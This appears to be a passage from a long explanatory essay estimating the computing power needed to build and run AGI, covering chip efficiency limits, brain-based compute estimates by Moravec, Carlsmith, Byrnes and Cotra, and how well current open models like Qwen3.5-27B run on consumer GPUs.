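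Processing in memory would change this by placing small arithmetic circuits beside the stored parameters, so the parameters don't have to be moved. A single copy could then run fast without hundreds of others to share the fetching. Cannell imagines two machines at the same price. The one with processing in memory runs 1,000 different minds at a hundred times human speed, while the conventional one runs 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed. Claimed energy savings range from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold, but no such chip has displaced the GPU. Ho and colleagues exclude these chips from their limit, along with analog and reversible designs.

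Specialised chips, however, save energy by giving up flexibility, which researchers need while they are still trying many kinds of program. Processing in memory might therefore help run a finished system sooner than it helps researchers find the right program.

### Cannell's series of barriers

Cannell describes the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors per chip, as a series of barriers, each of which stops progress in some kinds of computer while narrower kinds keep improving. The first barrier affected processors that do one operation after another. As transistors shrank, engineers used to lower the voltage, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. That ended in the mid-2000s, and further progress came from doing many operations in parallel, which suits GPUs.

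He expects energy to be the next barrier. It will stop improvement in every machine that keeps memory and arithmetic apart, including GPUs, while designs that combine the two will keep improving. Eventually transistors will reach their minimum size, and then only exotic machines such as reversible or quantum computers could go further.

Estimates of how close chips are to the energy barrier depend on what share of transistors is assumed to switch in each cycle. Cannell assumed that half of the RTX 4090's 76 billion transistors do. At 450 watts, that gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, two or three times the roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ he expects at the end of conventional scaling. A critic did the same calculation for an iPhone chip and got 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is already below the supposed minimum. The assumed share is the most likely source of the error, and Cannell agreed that it was probably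 too high. If the share is a tenth, as Ho and colleagues assume, the 4090 uses about 13 times his minimum energy per switch.

Designers can also reduce the number of switches per operation. A chip with Cannell's energy per switch and 300 switches per operation, the middle of the 2023 paper's range, would reach 1.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is within the paper's margin of error and about 70 times better than the H100. So he and Ho's group disagree less about the physics than the "factor of two or three" suggests. Cannell gave a 95% chance that training would become ten times cheaper within 20 years and a 65% chance that it would become a hundred times cheaper.

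Cannell thinks the main obstacle to the first AGI is knowledge, not energy, and that current GPUs are probably sufficient for an early version. In another exchange, a critic objected that many missing things would each be enough if we had them, and that we should call the obstacle whichever one people are likeliest to obtain first. The critic expected larger models on huge supercomputers to come before an insight that makes them unnecessary. Their disagreement repeats the old one between McCarthy and Moravec, though Cannell and the critic agree that the hardware to run the system may already exist.

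### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips are still improving

Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI is known for methods that let models run with shorter numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that hardware progress is nearly over. He believes that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that designers then added a series of features that can each be added only once: first 16-bit numbers, then special circuits for matrix arithmetic, faster memory, hardware for moving data, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks that even shorter numbers would only replace one drawback with another. Improvements to whole racks of GPUs remain, but he expects these to run out in 2026 or 2027.

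He also claims that each equal step of progress takes a multiple of the resources of the last one. Exponentially better GPUs used to offset this growth. Once they stop improving, the cost of each step rises exponentially, and he expected scaling to last one or two more years. His definition of AGI includes physical work, which he thinks robots will seldom do economically, so part of his conclusion does not depend on chips.

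His point about memory is sound. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on a chip but couldn't supply it with data, and the 90,000 uses per fetched number show how bad the mismatch could get. But he exaggerates when he says memory takes up almost all of a chip's area. According to 2026 slides by the computer architect John Hennessy, memory takes up 44% of the area of Google's TPU v2, a 2017 chip, and arithmetic takes up 39%. In the core of an ordinary processor, the cache takes up 33% and arithmetic 21%.

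The evidence on number formats partly supports Dettmers. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that its 4-bit format trained a large Llama model 1.9 times as fast as an 8-bit one, tripled peak speed when running models, and lowered scores by about one percentage point on most of the tests. These are a vendor's figures, but they suggest that the last of his one-off features brought a large gain, and it was still spreading when he wrote. Chips can also improve without shorter numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, the B300, a later chip of the Blackwell generation, can do over 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the B200. Rack designs could still improve too. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, reports that Nvidia was preparing 600-kilowatt racks for 2027. He explains that a rack works more efficiently the more GPUs it fits within reach of its copper cables. That reach is a physical limit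 of the sort Dettmers has in mind.

Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at Together AI, answered Dettmers within a week. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his post, recent training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a model often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could therefore get much more out of the same chips. He adds that the models available then had been trained on old hardware, so their quality was little indication of what newer clusters would achieve.

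The 20% figure is accurate for one well-documented case. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Nesov calculates is about 20% of what an H100 can do with 8-bit numbers. Perfect use would bring a fivefold gain, but only once, which is also the weakness of the features on Dettmers's list. The low figure for running models is partly due to the memory problem. A chip that serves one user can use all of its memory bandwidth but only 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Better software can help by grouping users together, but it can't make the memory faster.

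Fu was right that newer hardware had yet to show its effect. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 GPUs coming next (The Next Web, 2026). He declared in the same post that AGI had arrived, though he had a commercial interest in saying so because Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips. The training run shows what a larger number of newer chips can do, but not whether the chips of 2028 will be much better than those of 2026, which Dettmers doubts.

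When the two debated in January, in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Dettmers again stressed data movement, while Fu stressed the performance that people leave unused. Both can be right, because physics leaves much room for more efficient arithmetic, but memory and cost may keep engineers from using most of it.

Even if chips stopped improving today, AGI might still arrive. Companies could build more chips, though how many they can make by 2030 is a separate question. Researchers could also find more efficient methods, such as those behind KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation on unchanged GPUs. Dettmers himself has made progress through better methods. In 2024 he raised a small model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 0% to 24%, largely by correcting its misspelled function names and unclosed commands. In January 2026 his group released a coding model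 developed with 32 and later 96 GPUs, although it learned from a model that others had trained at greater expense. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* responds to one of his earlier essays, but its objection also applies here. A hardware limit is evidence against a particular method, such as simulating a whole brain, and a different program might need far less computing power.

### Cheaper experiments

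A stall in hardware progress would hurt the people trying to build AGI more than the people who will run it. If one H100 can run a finished AGI, running it doesn't require better chips, but researchers still working out how to build it benefit from every improvement.

Behemoth's training took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 390 trillion operations per second and 700 watts per GPU, that requires 25 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $2.5 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At the estimated limit for 8-bit numbers, with every circuit in full use and memory ignored, the electricity would cost about $1,200, roughly 1/2,000 as much. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips.

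In the hypothetical search from the opening section, a million chips need 1,000 months to test 100,000 designs. If electricity limits how much computing the researchers can do, a 207-fold gain in efficiency would shorten the search to about five months, and a tenfold gain would shorten it to about eight years.

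## What brains suggest about running and about building

Physics limits the energy per operation, but we can't use it to work out how many operations a mind needs. Researchers look instead at the human brain, the one system that certainly does what advanced AI is meant to do. The brain's rate of computation bears on the computing power needed to run an AI. The computation that went into producing the brain bears on the computing power needed to build one, and its amount depends on whether we count only a person's upbringing or also the evolution that came before it.

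### Why the brain gives an upper bound

If a certain amount of arithmetic per second reproduces what a brain does, then that amount is enough, but a well-designed program may need less. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is steel. By working out how many bricks do the job of that much steel, the builder might find that 100,000 are enough. She still wouldn't know the smallest number that would do, because a better design might need fewer.

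The bound applies only to people who have the right program, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. So the argument supports the claim about running a finished system, but it does not show how much computing power a first, clumsy AI would need.

People disagree about how far below the bound a good design could go. Some expect AI to become far more efficient than brains, because evolution hardly ever selected our ancestors for writing software or inventing technology. Others expect it to stay far less efficient for a long time, because evolution has produced finely tuned machinery in the brain that programmers will struggle to copy. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view and has limited sympathy for the first. He guesses that leaving out the sense of smell and other things an AI scientist doesn't need might halve the computing power needed. He sees more room for savings in the differences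 between neurons (nerve cells) and chips. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, mainly compensates for very slow nerve signals. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the bound can't be far above the true minimum for a system that has to do everything a person can.

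### Moravec's retina

In 1998 Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements in an image. By his estimate it makes about a million such detections per image and processes ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

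1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing how a neuron works. The total allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

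The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling from the retina to the brain. He scaled by volume, but he also gave the retina 100 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's total. Scaling by neurons would give 10¹², a hundredth of his estimate for the brain. The retina may also do more than detect edges and movements. According to Carlsmith, some artificial networks that closely imitate single neurons need between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If each of the retina's million output cells needed even 10⁷, the retina alone would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for it. Carlsmith gives little weight to either kind of estimate, partly because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina.

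Moravec thought chess confirmed his estimate of the brain's computing power, but his comparison measured how good chess programs were in 1997 and is little evidence about brains. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated the machine at 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the modern chess program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 PC, which is thousands of times slower than Deep Blue. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov was therefore using far less than 1/30,000 of his brainpower.

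### Carlsmith's synapses

Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives most weight to a different method. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. The method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the effect of one spike.

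| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Many older estimates assumed that neurons spike around 100 times per second. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. One study he cites calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. By the same calculation, the cortex would need more energy at 1.8 spikes per second than the whole brain normally uses. Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells.

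The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers a single addition, which adds the strength of the synapse to the next neuron's voltage. In a real synapse the effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and one engineer allows 40 FLOP to model that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for processes that nobody understands yet.

A brain simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. With the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic and fairly detailed model of a neuron, this takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Simpler models need 10¹⁵ or even 10¹³. Carlsmith adds another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which changes the strengths of the synapses. He expects hormone-like signals and the brain's other cells to add little, because they mostly act more slowly and less precisely. None of these additions moves his total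 far outside the range in the table.

Carlsmith's assumption that arithmetic is needed only when a spike arrives matters more than most of these details. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would perform between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ updates per second.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. (The second judgement draws partly on the brain's energy use and the Landauer bound.) He warns that neuroscience, which these estimates rely on, has very large gaps. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. Two researchers also applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated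 microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. They found some structure in the data but couldn't work out how the chip processed information.

Experts also start from different defaults. Some accept a simple model that has worked unless there is evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full biochemistry of the cell and want evidence before leaving any of it out. Because so little is known, the choice of default can determine the answer.

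### Byrnes's gaming PC

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* uses Carlsmith's method with lower numbers. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, a figure he traces to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1 and is comfortable with one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

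He would then divide by about another 100, because an AI designer doesn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator and having the simulated calculator multiply them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, yet a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a PC a thousand times faster. Less faithful imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

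Byrnes says he has no justification for the exact factor, which he uses as a safety margin. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as "a very conservative upper bound", close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an RTX 4090. He bases his 75% odds for the 2023 gaming PC on this. He gives 85% odds that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run a human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or better. Both odds are far more optimistic than the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus.

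The safety margin depends on someone understanding how the brain learns. Without that understanding, developers would have to imitate the brain's hardware in detail, as an exact Nintendo emulator imitates the console's, and could need thousands of times more computing power.

### How much does a person know?

An AGI that needs little arithmetic could still need too much memory. The obvious way to estimate the memory needed is to count the brain's synapses. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which makes 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090.

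Byrnes thinks the brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and guesses that its 175 billion parameters would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that it contains about 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary and trivia as any person knows, so a person's knowledge of these would take up about one gigabyte. He guesses that this knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. He checks the total by noting that someone would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years to reach it, which seems to him, if anything, too much.

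That leaves about a thousand synapses for every stored bit. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information. If one fact enters into a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can keep one copy and look it up. The visual cortex probably has to learn to recognise edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas an artificial network learns this once and reuses the same parameters everywhere.

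An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read ten gigabytes a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks this is probably more than enough, since people don't search everything they know for each thought. They often need a reminder to recall an old memory, which suggests that most of what they know is unused at any moment.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might take up three gigabytes after compression, and Peek also knew phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now feels comfortable only with a limit of 100 gigabytes. That much data would no longer fit on the card, and the card's memory could transfer that amount only ten times a second.

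Byrnes also corrected himself for confusing the information a brain uses with the room it needs for learning. He now pictures the cortex as holding a small model of the world that the person believes, along with a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Something similar would explain why AI researchers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. If he is right, a system needs much more memory while it learns than afterwards, so a machine that can run it may be too small to train it. A system that keeps learning on the job would also need some of that extra room, but Byrnes thinks this affects less than 1% of the brain's activity. He did not change either of his probability estimates.

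He also lists ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it with scale for years. He ranks possibilities he hasn't thought of second. The third is that his memory argument is confused and an AGI really needs 10 to 100 terabytes. The last is that people might settle on a needlessly complicated program in which a small part does all the useful computation, though he expects somebody to notice this within three years.

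### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell argued for the larger memory in comments on Byrnes's post. His estimate of about 1,000 GPUs comes from counting synapses. Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models, calculated that 68 terabytes of connection strengths would need 960 data-centre GPUs, costing about $24 million.

Cannell doesn't dispute that the brain's knowledge might compress to a small size, but he argues that compression makes a program slower. A compact neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, for example, but a computer then has to use every parameter to find the colour of a single point. With a large, mostly empty table, it can look up the point almost at once. Cannell thinks the brain uses the large, fast form and that a ten-gigabyte copy of it would need far more arithmetic than Byrnes allows.

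He also thinks FLOP/s on a GPU are the wrong unit for this comparison. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are full tables of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, since each neuron connects to only a few of the neurons around it. Most entries in a table of these connections would be zeros, and the GPU would still spend time multiplying them. Cannell estimates that 10¹⁴ synapses would become at least 10¹⁵ table entries. Updating them 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Even without the zeros, a machine running a single copy would have to fetch about one byte for every operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which alone would take 100 RTX 4090s.

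Byrnes answered the point about compression by comparing GPT-3 with the brain. He assumed that the areas of the cortex that do roughly what GPT-3 does make up a tenth of the whole, and so perform 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, it uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the compact model seems to need ten times less arithmetic than the brain, not more. Cannell used a tenth of Byrnes's figure for the brain and a somewhat higher one for GPT-3, and found that the two were about equal. Both results are weak evidence because they depend on treating one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought.

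The calculator example also applies to the objection about sparse wiring. Cannell's figure of 10¹⁷ is for running the brain's own circuit on a GPU, and a designer who understood what the circuit did might be able to write a program that did the same thing without reproducing it. But no one has yet explained the cortex well enough to write such a program, and until somebody does, Cannell's figures are a reasonable guess at the computing power a close imitation would need.

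If Cannell is right, Byrnes's gaming PC could not run an AGI, and governments would have a better chance of keeping track of AGIs. The claim about running would still hold by a wide margin. AI companies already train models on more than 100,000 chips, which is enough for a hundred groups of 1,000 GPUs, and by Cannell's account each group could run about 1,000 copies of its network.

### One upbringing

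The same brain figures give an estimate of the computation needed to raise a capable person. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s an upbringing takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took about 5 × 10²⁵.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | 20-year upbringing (FLOP) | GPT-3's training, in upbringings | Behemoth's training, in upbringings |
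|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 50 | 8,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 5 | 800 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 0.5 | 80 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.005 | 0.8 |

By Byrnes's figure, OpenAI had by 2020 trained a model with more computation than a human brain performs during an upbringing, yet the model clearly could not do an engineer's work. 100,000 GPUs, each running at the speed Meta reported for Behemoth, could now perform an upbringing's worth of computation in 27 minutes. Unless the brain's true rate is near the top of Carlsmith's range, companies have had more than enough computing power for a single upbringing for years. They lack a training method that learns as much as a child does from the same amount of computation.

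A child's brain gets its way of learning from its genes. Byrnes thinks the part that programmers would have to copy is modest, and that a small team could find the right settings "with some trial-and-error". The upbringing figure doesn't include the compute for those experiments. If researchers needed 100,000 trials of a full upbringing each, as in the invented search from the opening section, the total would be 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 100,000 GPUs that can run one upbringing in 27 minutes would take five years to run them all.

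### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, was working on the building question at the same time. Carlsmith says that her investigation draws on his estimates, but that they play a different role there than in forecasts like Moravec's of when chips would match a brain. Cotra asked when anyone could afford to train a system with the effects of an industrial revolution, which she called transformative AI (TAI). In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report, she compared several biological quantities that might indicate how much computation the training would take.

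Her lifetime anchor also estimates the computation a brain performs during an upbringing, but with slightly different numbers. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all the nervous systems that lived between the first animals with neurons and modern humans. Most of them belonged to tiny creatures such as worms. Cotra estimated that together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or around 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years. She gave this anchor a weight of 10% and most of the remaining weight to intermediate estimates. These start from a network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain, and use the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.

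The two anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, although both lead to the same human brain, running at the same speed. The lifetime anchor covers one training run with a learning method that already works, while the evolution anchor covers the search for that method. In that search, each animal was a trial of one set of genes, and nearly all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP went into lives that left no trace in the human brain. It would therefore be a mistake to use the evolution figure as an estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind.

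Repeating evolution's search would take the 2-gigawatt Rubin data centre from the previous section about 130 billion years, working at full speed, to perform the 10⁴¹ operations. But AI researchers have advantages that evolution lacked. Natural selection acts on an animal's whole set of genes, and only after the animal has lived with it, while the training of a neural network calculates how each parameter should change after every batch of examples. People can also work out why a design failed and stop a bad trial early.

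### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that none of these anchors is very informative about AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Engineers and evolution use energy in different ways, so the amount one needed is no guide to what the other will need. He thinks the same is true of computation. In his view, the amount required falls as researchers learn more, so a fixed number from biology can't be used to predict when they will build AGI.

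Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were useful for setting rough limits on the date, not for pinpointing it. This is a fair defence of the evolution anchor as a very high ceiling, but it works less well for the lifetime anchor as a floor, because a method that learns better than a child would need less computation than a child's brain does while growing up. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the middle of Cotra's range, where the forecast depends on how today's networks learn, which a single discovery could change.

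Even if his argument is right, computing power could still be important for building AI. Researchers may need less of it as they learn more, but much of what they know about neural networks comes from training them, which itself takes computing power.

### Was evolution lucky?

Another problem with the evolution anchor is that even 10⁴¹ FLOP could be too low, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth through unusual luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines this problem. Many people had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so before long. But people can only ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve on a planet where it did. If it evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would look back on an unbroken history leading to themselves,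 and they might well conclude that it had been fairly easy. Earth may be such a planet, in which case a typical search using the same 10⁴¹ FLOP would fail.

Evidence from other species can reduce this worry. Octopuses and crows evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from mammals. People would exist to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever, so luck in the human line doesn't explain their intelligence. Such cases suggest that evolution can get at least some of the way to human intelligence without extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the last steps, which only our ancestors took.

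The answer also depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. On one view, a person should favour theories on which more observers like her exist, which makes it likely that intelligence evolves easily. Other views don't give theories extra weight for having more observers. After considering these views, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a weaker, probabilistic form of the evolutionary argument largely holds. It supports the belief that people can build a human-level AI, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the number of trials needed.

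### Twenty, or several hundred million?

The puzzle from the opening section remains. Raising an engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes cites Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million for the same ratio. If a system runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a ratio of 300 million implies a final training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 20,000 times Behemoth's.

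No language model of GPT-3's time came close to such a ratio. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to read or write one token, typically a short word or part of a longer one. At three tokens a second, roughly the pace of human speech, running it for a year takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its training took about 10,000 times that. In 1998, Moravec imagined robot makers training their programs on factory supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copying the result into every robot. If the training took a year, it would use 1,000 times as much computation as running one robot for a year.

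The ratio depends mostly on how much experience a system learns from. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because the computer also has to calculate corrections. GPT-3's ratio of 10,000 therefore corresponds to over 3,000 years of continuous reading. A ratio of 300 million would require about 100 million years of experience, while a 20-year-old has only 20.

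The ratio of training to running computation also depends on how fast the finished system runs. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that took a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture. If it classifies ten pictures a second for a year, training took only about three times as much computation as that year of use. So there is no single ratio for AI, and Karnofsky's applies to a hypothetical system far larger than the ones people had measured.

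Carl Shulman has suggested why the human ratio is so low. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a model's size and its training data should grow together as training compute increases. By that rule, a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years. People don't live that long, so a brain that large evolved despite getting too little training. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He believes the brain's real capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills level off in a way that doesn't fit the theory well, and that the cortex learns differently from a language model.

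Cannell's explanation is similar, but he adds a reason why AI companies made the opposite choice. A brain has plentiful synapses but limited experience, so a large network that learns a lot from each example makes sense. GPUs have little memory, but companies can train on enormous amounts of text, which favours a smaller network trained for much longer. He estimates that the brain's language areas use 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP in learning, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which read almost 1,000 times as much text. GPT-3 therefore used perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation, a much smaller gap than the one in experience.

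If researchers found a method with the human ratio, and if Byrnes is right about running compute, then 1,000 gaming cards could train an AGI from scratch in about nine days. This assumes that the work divides efficiently among the cards and that memory isn't a bottleneck. During the search for the method, the same cards could test about 40 complete designs a year. That would be enough if the tenth design worked, but testing 100,000 designs would take over 2,000 years.

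## What deployed models need in order to run

With models that people already use, we can measure how much hardware a given level of ability takes and how that amount changes from year to year, whereas estimates based on the brain require guessing what program an AI would run. Open-weight models are the easiest to study because anyone can download and run them. For closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, outsiders can see little besides the price.

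A task's total computation is the computation per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Developers have greatly reduced the computation per token for a given ability, but the newest models use far more tokens. When people disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper to run, often one side is looking at the computation per token and the other at the number of tokens.

### One 2026 model on one gaming card

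Qwen3.5-27B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 27 billion parameters. Whether it can run on an RTX 4090, the card in Byrnes's estimate, depends mainly on memory. Epoch AI adds up three items:

memory = parameters + stored context + overhead

The stored context, or KV cache, holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch allows 6.6 gibibytes for 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for software overhead. (A gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes.) A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, and a 4-bit parameter takes about 0.54 bytes in practice.

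| Model and setting | Parameters | Stored context | Total with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, 16-bit | 50.3 GiB | 6.6 GiB | 58.9 GiB |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 4-bit | 13.6 GiB | 6.6 GiB | 22.2 GiB |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 4-bit, 20,000 tokens | 13.6 GiB | 15 GiB | 30.6 GiB |

Epoch counts 22.4 gibibytes of memory on the RTX 4090 and 29.8 on its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. At 4 bits, the Qwen model just fits on the older card. If it reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering, as some models do, it no longer fits on either card. The figures for stored context are based on a network with the same depth and width as Meta's Llama models, so Qwen's could differ, and developers have ways to shrink the stored context.

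The card is fast enough. Generating each token requires reading all 14.6 gigabytes of parameters, and the card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most almost 70 tokens per second, over 20 times the pace of speech. This uses less than 5% of the card's arithmetic capacity. At that speed and 450 watts, generating a million tokens would take about four hours and use about 18 cents' worth of electricity. Renting the same model online cost $1.56 per million generated tokens in September 2026, according to *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026).

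In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker describes running Qwen models of this size on an RTX 3090, an older card that has the same amount of memory and previously ran Llama 2. The speaker considers them better than Llama 3 405B, which has 15 times as many parameters and came out about a year and a half earlier. This is one user's opinion, but benchmark scores show a similar trend.

### How developers make models smaller

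In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September 2024. Another company, DeepSeek, then trained a Qwen network of the same size on text written by DeepSeek's much larger model R1. By January 2025 the resulting model scored 62%, according to Epoch's figures. It needs no more memory for its parameters, but it writes out long reasoning before it answers, so each answer takes more computation. As with Braun's small chess network, the larger model had to be built first.

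Storing a model's parameters as lower-precision numbers, called quantisation, shrinks Qwen3.5-27B from 59 gibibytes to 22. Rounding each parameter to one of a few values loses some information, though with Nvidia's 4-bit format, scores on most tests fell by only about one percentage point. Coarser rounding would let bigger models fit on the same card, but Epoch warns that output quality tends to suffer.

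Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. In the usual design, a mixture of experts, a layer contains many blocks, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. One Qwen 3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, so it needs about a ninth of the arithmetic per token that the 27-billion-parameter model does. It must still keep all 35 billion in memory, because the next token may need different blocks. It takes 26.2 gibibytes by Epoch's formula, which is too much for an RTX 4090. Sparse designs therefore help a data centre that serves thousands of people from one copy more than a person with one card.

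DeepSeek combined a sparse design with two other techniques, one of which compresses the stored context. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits these three techniques with making DeepSeek-V3 the best open model of its time before reasoning training, with a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.

### How long a gaming card takes to catch up

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the best model that fits on one consumer graphics card lags behind the best model of any size. They used their memory formula to set a limit of 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. They fitted one straight line to the record scores of open models below the limit and another to the record scores of models of any size, then calculated the average time between the two lines.

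| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

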